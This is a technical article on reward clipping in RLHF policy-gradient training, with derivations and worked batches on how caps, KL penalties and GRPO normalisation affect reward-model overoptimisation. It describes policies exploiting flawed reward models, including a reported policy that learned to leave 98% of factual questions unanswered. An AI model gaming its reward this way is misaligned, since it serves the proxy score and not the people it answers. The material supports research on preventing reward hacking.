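# Reward clipping in policy-gradient training: how it limits overoptimisation and when it fails

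## Reward models, policy gradients and overoptimisation

Reward clipping in reinforcement learning replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit of that range before the model trains on it. Engineers who train language models on human preferences use it to stabilise training and to keep the model from exploiting extreme scores produced by a flawed scoring system, though it does not always prevent this exploitation.

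Reward clipping is one step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It comes after a reward model produces scores and before a training rule uses them to update the language model.

### From preferences to scores

RLHF starts from a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF relies on human judgements.

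*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and trained a reward model on them. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number for the whole response instead of predicting the next word.

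To get from "people preferred A to B" to a number, the method borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

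$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 1 and 3, adding 100 to both leaves the loss unchanged. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. The offset can therefore be 100 on one prompt and −40 on the next, and it can't be determined from any amount of preference data.

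The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless for most purposes, but it is a problem for clipping because a cap (the upper limit of the clipping range) acts on the score itself. A cap of 5 leaves the pair (1, 3) unchanged but turns (101, 103) into (5, 5), which erases the preference that the labellers expressed. Both pairs give the same loss, so the loss provides no basis for choosing a cap.

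The usual remedy is to fix a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues add a constant to the reward model so that the answers written by their labellers score 0 on average. That settles one offset for the whole dataset, but the offsets between prompts remain whatever training happened to leave behind. The same cap may therefore bite hard on one prompt and never on another. (The unit of the scale is on firmer ground than its zero. In a well-calibrated reward model a one-point gap always stands for the same 73%.)

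Reward model scores also depend on the quality of the human judgements used for training. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of these labellers predicted another group's choices with just under 70% accuracy. The judgements are consistent enough to learn from, but they leave a lot of room for error in the scores.

### From scores to updates

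Once the reward model exists, its parameters stay fixed and training moves to the policy. The policy generates a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Policy-gradient methods compute the direction of that update. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $J$ for the expected reward, the formula for a single prompt and response is

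$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The bracketed factor sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative value reverses the move. The baseline $b(x)$ is a reference level that may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

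Subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and so is its product with any constant. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), who write the formula token by token in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, point out that different baselines give gradient estimates with the same expected value but different variance. Without a baseline, a policy whose responses all score between 101 and 103 would get a large push towards every response it sampled, and the useful signal would be the small differences between those pushes.

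The best-known baseline is the policy's expected reward from its current position. With this baseline, the bracket becomes the advantage, which is how much better this response scored than the policy usually does. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, gets the expected reward from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict it during training. PPO is computationally demanding because, as Zheng and colleagues note, four models have to work together: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy. PPO also includes policy-ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability. This is often confused with reward clipping, but it does not change the reward.

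Newer methods often drop the critic. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 7, their mean is 3, and subtracting it gives advantages of −2, −1, −1 and +4 before the division. Adding 100 to every score raises the mean by 100 too and leaves the advantages unchanged, so the reward model's arbitrary zero has no effect. The response that scored 7 gets by far the largest push, and it raises the mean enough that the two responses that scored 2 get negative advantages. This is what training should do if the 7 reflects real quality, but if the 7 is a mistake by the reward model, the mistake dominates the update, which is what a cap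 is meant to limit.

### The KL penalty

Most RLHF runs already contain another safeguard. Engineers charge the policy for drifting away from the base policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the new probability and the old. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The full objective is

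$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

and the weight $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Zheng and colleagues give the penalty two jobs. It keeps the policy from settling too early on a single style of answer, and it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

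$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, then rescales the products to sum to one. Adding $f(x)$ to every score multiplies all of these products by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. The reward's zero point therefore has no effect at any stage from preference data to optimal policy, unless the reward is capped.

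The exponential also makes the optimum sensitive to reward errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that overrates one response by one point raises that response's odds against other responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The objective favours moving the policy towards this optimum, though a finite training run may not reach it. Whether the penalty alone can prevent overoptimisation depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

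### Overoptimisation

The policy trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want from the answers, and it is not available as a number during training. Overoptimisation is the stage at which further training still raises the proxy reward while the true objective stalls or falls. An exploit is a response that scores high without serving the true objective.

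Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, as judged by the same metric. An overoptimised policy improves on its metric even for new prompts, but the metric is wrong. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that are unhelpful and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

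Overoptimisation arises partly because the reward model scores text unlike the text it was trained on. Its training pairs come from the starting policy, and each update moves the policy further from there. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses overoptimisation as this kind of distribution shift. In that analysis, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data.

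Measuring overoptimisation is hard because it requires many new human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a method that most later experiments copy. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. They used the gold score, which the policies never trained on, to measure performance on the true objective throughout training.

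It rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

where $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The team also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ with its own constants. They settled on that form from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then held up in a run with 60,000, which is a better test than most fitted curves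 get.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. This result bears on the case for other safeguards, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend heavily on the training settings. Because the experiments use a gold model to score the policy, they also don't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

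More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score their proxies could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, raising the score by buying more labels is expensive. They tested only best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training.

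The closest recent evidence on policy training comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026). They trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps against Bradley–Terry proxies with a KL penalty, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse. The team credits the KL penalty for this, since the clearest decline came in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. Their conclusion is more favourable to the penalty than the results of the 2022 experiments were.

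Behaviour can change markedly even when the average stays flat. One proxy favoured responses that looked diligent. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy left 21% of plain factual questions unanswered. After training against that proxy, it left 98% unanswered and typically explained how the user could look up the answer instead.

In other setups the gold score does fall. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. A weaker language model graded each answer against a written checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of items that the answer satisfied. A stronger model supplied the gold score on a separate medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The policy therefore overoptimised the reward even though the reward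 could not exceed 1.

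## How reward clipping changes the training update

Unlike the checklist in the medical experiment, a Bradley–Terry reward model has no built-in maximum score. Reward clipping supplies one.

### Fixed caps and running clips

The symmetric form of clipping has a single setting, a positive number $c$:

$$\text{clip}(r,-c,c) = \max\big(-c,\ \min(r,c)\big)$$

With $c = 4$, a score of 12 becomes 4, a score of −9 becomes −4, and a score of 3.9 is unchanged. *ODIN* (2024), a study of policies that exploit reward models by writing longer answers, clips rewards this way. Its PPO experiments compare limits of 2 and 4 with no limit.

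A one-sided cap, $\min(r,c)$, leaves low scores unchanged. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply one at 5.0 in some of their PPO runs. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so it's the upper limit that matters for exploits. A lower limit mainly helps with stability.

Both forms use a fixed cap, which someone has to choose on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The running clip takes its range from the data instead. In Fu and colleagues' version, the code tracks the running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards and applies $\text{clip}(r, \mu - s, \mu + s)$. Zheng and colleagues normalise first and clip second:

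$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

This is the same operation with a range of $\delta$ standard deviations on either side of the mean, followed by a change of units. The range can be very narrow. With $\delta = 0.3$, one of their settings, about three quarters of scores would fall outside the range if the scores were normally distributed. The reward would then be nearly binary, at +0.3 for most above-average responses and −0.3 for most below-average ones.

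A running clip adapts to the reward model's scale, but it also adapts to the exploit. Suppose that honest answers all score 2, exploits all score 12, and exploits make up a share $p$ of recent responses. The upper limit $\mu + s$ is then

$$2 + 10\big(p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$$

When 1% of responses are exploits, the limit is about 3.1. At 10% it is 6, and at 50% it reaches 12, the exploit's own score. From then on the clip no longer touches the exploit, provided the running statistics keep up with the policy. A fixed cap of 4 would still be at 4. (The running clip did not prevent overoptimisation in Fu and colleagues' own test.)

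### Clipping before the KL penalty

In the usual form, the code clips the reward model's score first and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards. *ODIN* writes the result as

$$\hat r(x,y) = \text{clip}\big(r(x,y),-c,c\big) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio for a single response is an estimate of the KL divergence. It is not clipped, so a response that drifts further from the base policy always receives a larger penalty.

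In PPO, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, works through a three-token response with a score of 0.4 and log-ratios of about −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With $\beta = 0.15$, the token rewards are roughly 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. Only the last includes the score, so capping the score would change only that reward.

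The order of clipping and subtracting the penalty matters most when responses tie at the cap. Suppose the cap is 3 and $\beta = 0.1$. An honest answer scores 3 and has a log-ratio of 1. An exploit scores 12 and has a log-ratio of 8, which means the policy now produces it about 3,000 times as often as the base policy did. Clipping first gives the honest answer $3 - 0.1 = 2.9$ and the exploit $3 - 0.8 = 2.2$, so the honest answer ranks higher. Subtracting the penalty first still gives the honest answer 2.9, but the exploit gets $12 - 0.8 = 11.2$, which is then clipped to 3. The exploit now ranks higher because its penalty only reduced reward that the cap would have removed anyway.

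Even when applied in the right order, the penalty can't separate the two responses at the start of training, because the policy hasn't changed yet and both log-ratios are zero. The penalty measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, regardless of how strange the response is.

### Why training still reinforces a saturated response

Saturated responses, those scoring at or above the cap, can still contribute to the gradient, even though the graph of $\min(r,c)$ is flat above the cap and its slope there is zero. The belief that they contribute nothing is probably the most common misunderstanding of reward clipping.

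The slope would matter if training differentiated the reward. A policy gradient differentiates only the probability of producing each response. With $\tilde r$ for the clipped score, the expected reward on one prompt is a sum over all possible responses, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\tilde r(x,y) = \sum_y \tilde r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

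The clipped score doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it simply multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator, known as REINFORCE, for RLHF and treats the whole response as a single action. The multiplier in that paper also includes the KL penalty, which does depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the penalty adds nothing to the gradient on average, for the same reason that a baseline adds nothing.

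Leaving the penalty aside, a saturated response therefore has an advantage of $c - b(x)$, the cap minus the baseline. As long as the policy's average reward is below the cap, the advantage is positive, so the update makes the response more likely. Under a cap of 4, an exploit that scores 12 gets the same advantage as an honest answer to the same prompt that scores 4.

The push weakens as saturated responses take over. If they make up a share $p$ of the policy's output and the rest average $u$, the expected reward is $pc + (1-p)u$. Subtracting this from $c$ gives a saturated response an advantage of

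$$(1-p)(c-u)$$

With $c = 4$ and $u = 2$, the advantage is 1 when half of the responses are saturated and 0.2 when 90% are. It reaches zero only when every response is saturated. All responses then have the same clipped reward, so the reward doesn't favour one over another, and any exploits among them remain.

With a small sample, the signal can vanish earlier by chance. If all four responses in a group are saturated, their clipped scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty still contributes to that group's update. This happens in about 6% of groups when half of the policy's responses are saturated, and in about 66% when 90% are. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same situation in groups where every answer is correct and earns a reward of 1.

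*Save Your Saturated Data* also derives the effect of adding artificial responses with zero reward during training. Adding one to a group of four correct answers gives each correct answer a normalised advantage of about +0.45. This restores a gradient, but in a clipped group it would reinforce honest answers and exploits equally.

PPO takes its baseline from the critic rather than from the other responses in the batch, so a batch in which every reward is clipped to $c$ still updates the policy until the critic has learned to predict $c$.

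### One batch in numbers

Suppose the policy answers one prompt four times. Three honest answers score 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth, an exploit, scores 12. The advantages below use the batch mean as the baseline and leave out the KL penalty.

| Response | Score | No cap | Cap of 4 | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak honest answer | 1 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Middling honest answer | 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
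| Best honest answer | 3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Exploit | 12 | +7.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 |

Without a cap, the exploit raises the mean reward to 4.5, above every honest score, so the update makes all three honest answers less likely. A cap of 4 lowers the mean to 2.5. The exploit's advantage (its reward minus the mean) falls to a fifth of its former size, and the best honest answer's advantage rises from −1.5 to +0.5, so the update makes that answer more likely.

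The sign change is as important as the smaller push, because the update now reinforces a good answer as well as a bad one. But the exploit still gets three times as much reinforcement as the best honest answer. With a cap of 3, both get the same reinforcement.

Lower caps start to remove reward differences between honest answers. With a cap of 2, the exploit and two honest answers of different quality get the same clipped reward, so all three have an advantage of +0.25. With a cap of 1, every response gets the same clipped reward, so all the advantages are zero.

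A different baseline can change these numbers without changing their proportions. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. The other three responses in this batch average 2, so the exploit's advantage is 10 without a cap, 2 with a cap of 4 and 1 with a cap of 3. As before, the caps reduce the advantage to a fifth and a tenth of its uncapped value.

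### What normalisation undoes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation of the batch is about 4.39 without a cap, 1.12 with a cap of 4 and 0.83 with a cap of 3. Clipping shrinks both the advantages and the divisor, so the division reverses much of the reduction in the advantages.

| Response | No cap | Cap of 4 | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
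| Weak honest answer | −0.80 | −1.34 | −1.51 |
| Middling honest answer | −0.57 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Best honest answer | −0.34 | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| Exploit | +1.71 | +1.34 | +0.90 |

The cap of 4 had cut the exploit's advantage by 80%. After normalisation the cut is only about 22%, from 1.71 to 1.34.

After the division, only the change in the responses' relative positions remains. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the same divisor applies to every response in a group, so it sets the size of the update for a prompt but not the relative weight of the responses. The best honest answer's advantage still goes from negative to positive and, with a cap of 3, still equals the exploit's.

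GRPO's normalisation also limits the effect of outliers. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no normalised advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. For four responses, this limit is about 1.73, so the exploit's advantage of 1.71 is already close to it. Raising the exploit's reward from 12 to 1,002 would increase its advantage by only about 0.02.

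An extreme score therefore does its damage by reducing the differences between the honest answers' advantages, which Li and colleagues show shrink towards zero as the outlier grows. In the batch above, the advantages of the best and worst honest answers are 0.46 apart without a cap. With the exploit at 1,002, the gap is less than 0.005, and the update penalises all three honest answers almost equally. A cap of 4 widens the gap to 1.79. Under GRPO, this wider gap is a better reason to clip than the modest cut in the exploit's advantage.

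Li and colleagues prove that a baseline that ignores outliers, such as the median, does not fix the problem when every response shares one divisor. If the divisor stays moderate, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the honest answers again end up with nearly the same advantage. The outlier must be bounded before the division, which a cap on the reward does. A cap on the normalised advantages would come too late, because the division would already have squeezed the honest answers together.

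Clipping can also cause normalisation to exaggerate small differences in reward. Suppose the cap is 5 and a group of four responses scores 4.9, 7, 9 and 12. After clipping, the rewards are 4.9, 5, 5 and 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the small standard deviation gives advantages of −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58. The first response is only 0.1 below the cap, but it gets the most negative advantage possible in a group of four.

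*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same stretching in agents that receive small extra rewards at each step. When those rewards account for most of the variation in a group, normalisation cancels the weight the designers gave them. In the paper's setup, each normalisation pool held up to 200 steps, so a single advantage could reach about 14.

Some recent work drops the division for this reason. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which normalisation turns rewards of (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) into nearly the same advantages. In its comparison, training without the division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied answers without the division when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style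 model. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

These comparisons are about normalisation rather than clipping, but a cap that lowers many rewards can leave them nearly equal, which is when dividing by the standard deviation does the most harm. An engineer who wants a cap to reduce the size of updates therefore has a good reason to subtract the mean without dividing.

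PPO implementations often normalise too. The 2019 OpenAI code, as Hugging Face documents it, divides rewards by their standard deviation and then normalises the advantages over a minibatch covering many prompts and tokens. The bound of $\sqrt{G-1}$, with the minibatch size in place of $G$, is therefore much looser. One exploit also has less influence on the shared divisor, so a cap can change the exploit's own advantage more than it does in a GRPO group of four.

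### The effect on the critic

In PPO, clipping has a second effect, through the critic. The critic learns to predict the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, by minimising the squared error

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(x, y_{\le t}) - G_t)^2\big]$$

where $V$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens and $G_t$ is the return that followed. Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones. If the critic predicts 2 for the prompt in the worked batch, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1 for the honest answers and 100 for the exploit. One response out of four supplies 98% of the loss. With a cap of 4, the exploit's squared error is 4, or two thirds of the total. With a cap of 3 it is 1, the same as for the weakest and the best honest answers.

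The best single prediction for the batch is its mean reward, so the exploit raises the critic's estimate from 2 towards 4.5. Every honest answer to similar prompts then earns less than the critic predicts, even in later batches that contain no exploit. Under GRPO the distortion affects only the group that contains the exploit, because GRPO computes a new mean for each group.

The score comes at the end of the response, and the OpenAI code does not discount future rewards, so the score counts in full towards the return at every token. A 500-token exploit that scores 12 gives the critic 500 inflated targets, and capping the score lowers all of them.

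Fu and colleagues make a similar argument for bounding the reward. They hypothesise that large rewards increase the variance of the returns, which makes the critic's loss harder to minimise, and that the critic's errors then lead to unstable advantages and overly aggressive updates. In their experiments, the critic loss was steadier with a sigmoid-shaped reward, and this reward helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither tests a hard cap directly.

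Their supporting theorem is less useful in practice. If every per-step reward lies between −1 and 1, it bounds the variance of the return by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. RLHF code often sets $\gamma = 1$, as the OpenAI code and *ODIN* both do, which makes the bound infinite.

A quantity confined to $[-c, c]$ has a variance of at most $c^2$, so symmetric clipping at 4 keeps the variance of the final score at or below 16. This bound does not cover the KL penalties. Capping only high scores does not bound the variance, because a score of −50 can dominate the squared error as easily as an uncapped score of +50.

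The range of a running clip changes during training, so the same response can receive a reward of 3 early on and 6 later. The critic then has to fit a target that changes even for responses it has already been trained on.

### Other kinds of clipping

Several other steps in RLHF code are called clipping, but none of them changes the reward model's score. Some implementations use most of them together.

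Policy-ratio clipping applies when PPO takes several update steps on one batch. The algorithm tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ between a response's current probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. (Most implementations do this token by token.) With $A$ for the advantage, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

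When a response has a positive advantage and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$, this expression is flat, so the response contributes nothing to the reward gradient. The same happens when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. The flat region produces a zero gradient here because the ratio depends on $\theta$ and training differentiates it.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, training stops raising a response's probability once the response is 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch. The limit is the same whether the response scored 4 or 12. It resets with each batch, so an exploit can keep gaining probability over successive batches.

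In practice the limit may rarely apply. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it was active less than 5% of the time on average and that removing it did no harm in their runs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, conclude from a theoretical analysis that ratio clipping limits the statistical noise from large probability ratios and does not directly improve the optimisation. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, regard the flat regions as a defect and replace them with a smooth quadratic penalty.

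Gradient-norm clipping acts later, on the combined gradient of a whole batch. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the code scales it down without changing its direction. In the worked batch without a cap, this would shrink all four advantages by the same factor. The exploit would still determine the direction of the update, and the best honest answer would still lose probability.

Value clipping limits how far the critic's prediction can usefully move in one round of updates. This slows the critic's learning but doesn't change its target, so a score of 12 still enters the target as 12.

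Advantage clipping has the most similar effect to reward clipping. Zheng and colleagues found that a strict limit on advantages stabilised training in a similar way but was harder to tune, and they recommend constraining the reward instead. In the worked batch, limiting the original advantages to ±1.5 turns −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 and +7.5 into −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and +1.5. The exploit gets the same advantage as with a reward cap of 4, but the three honest answers are now penalised equally, which is another reason to prefer clipping the reward. The critic also still trains on the uncapped score.

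Some implementations also clip the KL term. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses a version that clips each response's log-ratio to $[-\tau, \tau]$. Rare responses with very large log-ratios make the estimated penalty noisy, and clipping reduces that noise. However, it also introduces a mismatch between the clipped penalty and the real one that more data does not remove.

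Clipping the KL term works against clipping the reward for exploits. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 10$, the penalty on a response cannot exceed 1. Once an exploit reaches that limit, drifting further does not increase its penalty. If its score is also above the reward cap, its total reward stays at $c - 1$ however much further the policy moves, and the penalty can no longer break ties between such responses.

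## When a cap on the reward blocks exploitation

A single update with a capped reward still makes an exploit more likely if its reward has reached the cap. Whether the cap prevents exploitation depends on the policy that many such updates eventually produce. With a KL penalty in the objective, there is an exact formula for that final policy.

### The optimal policy under a clipped reward

Without a cap, the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The derivation works for any reward function with an upper bound, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, so the clipped reward can simply take the place of $r$:

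$$\pi_c^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\text{clip}(r(x,y),-c,c)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The upper bound on the reward keeps $Z$ finite. Without one, $Z$ can be infinite, and then no optimal policy exists because for every policy there is a better one.

The clipped score lies between $-c$ and $c$, so the exponential lies between $e^{-c/\beta}$ and $e^{c/\beta}$. The odds between any two responses, or any two groups of responses, can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^{2c/\beta}$. (This bound and the conditions on the cap that follow from it are original derivations from the formula, not published results.)

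At common settings the bound is useless. With $c = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it is $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$, which would allow an exploit that the base policy produces once in a trillion responses to appear in every response after training. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million exploit stays at or below about 1% of responses requires $2c/\beta$ to be no more than about 9.2, which means a cap of at most 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$, or a $\beta$ of at least 1.1 with a cap of 5.

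The bound covers the worst case, in which the exploit scores $c$ and the honest answer $-c$. Usually the honest answers score much better than that. Suppose that good honest answers score $h$, exploits score above the cap, and the base policy produces $q$ exploits for every good honest answer. The optimal policy then produces exploits and good honest answers in the ratio

$$q \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{c - \min(h,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

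If the cap is at or below $h$, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at $q$, however high the exploits score. If the cap is above $h$, exploits outnumber good honest answers as soon as

$$c > h + \beta \log(1/q)$$

The cap has a small margin for error. With $\beta = 0.1$, an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million answers becomes more common than the honest answers when the cap is 1.4 points too high. If the base policy produces one exploit for every 20 good honest answers, a cap 0.3 points too high has the same effect.

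### As the KL penalty shrinks

The protection becomes all or nothing as $\beta$ approaches zero. Take a one-sided cap, $\min(r,c)$, and divide every exponential weight by $e^{c/\beta}$, which the rescaling by $Z$ cancels. Saturated responses now have a weight of 1, and a response that scores $d$ points below the cap has a weight of $e^{-d/\beta}$, which vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks. What remains is the base policy conditioned on reaching the cap:

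$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \pi_c^*(y\mid x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)/A & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the base policy's probability of a saturated response, which must be above zero. Dymetman proves this limit for binary rewards, where every response scores 0 or 1. The version for a one-sided cap is an original extension.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same optimum under a different penalty when the limit on drift is loose enough. They consider this case rare because a continuous reward usually has a single best response. A cap makes it common because every response that reaches the cap ties for the highest reward.

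In the limit of strong optimisation, the optimal policy produces only responses whose reward reaches the cap, and it keeps the base policy's ratio of exploits to honest answers among those responses. If some exploits reach the cap but no honest answers do, the optimal policy produces only exploits, even if the base policy almost never produced them.

An invented example shows both outcomes. On one prompt, the base policy produces a good honest answer with probability 0.02 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Good honest answers score 6, exploits score 20 and everything else scores 0. The table gives the shares of good honest answers and exploits in the optimal policy's output. The rest of the output scores 0.

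| Cap | Good honest answers, β = 1 | Exploits, β = 1 | Exploits, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.7% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 85.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 6.5 | 83.1% | 6.8% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 70.9% | over 99.9% |
| None | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A cap of 5 prevents exploits from taking over the policy. They still become about 36 times as common as in the base policy, because training shifts most of the probability of zero-scoring responses to other responses, including exploits. With $\beta = 1$, the share of good honest answers is highest when the cap equals their score.

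A cap that is slightly too high allows far more exploitation under the weaker penalty. Raising the cap from 6 to 6.5 increases exploits from about 5% to 88% of the output with $\beta = 0.1$, but only from 4% to 7% with $\beta = 1$.

This makes the arbitrary offsets between prompts a practical problem. Suppose the reward model scores every answer to a second prompt three points lower, so that honest answers get 3 and exploits get 17. A cap of 5 then has the same effect as a cap of 8 on the first prompt. Exploits make up about 25% of the output with $\beta = 1$ and nearly all of it with $\beta = 0.1$.

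### Heavy-tailed errors

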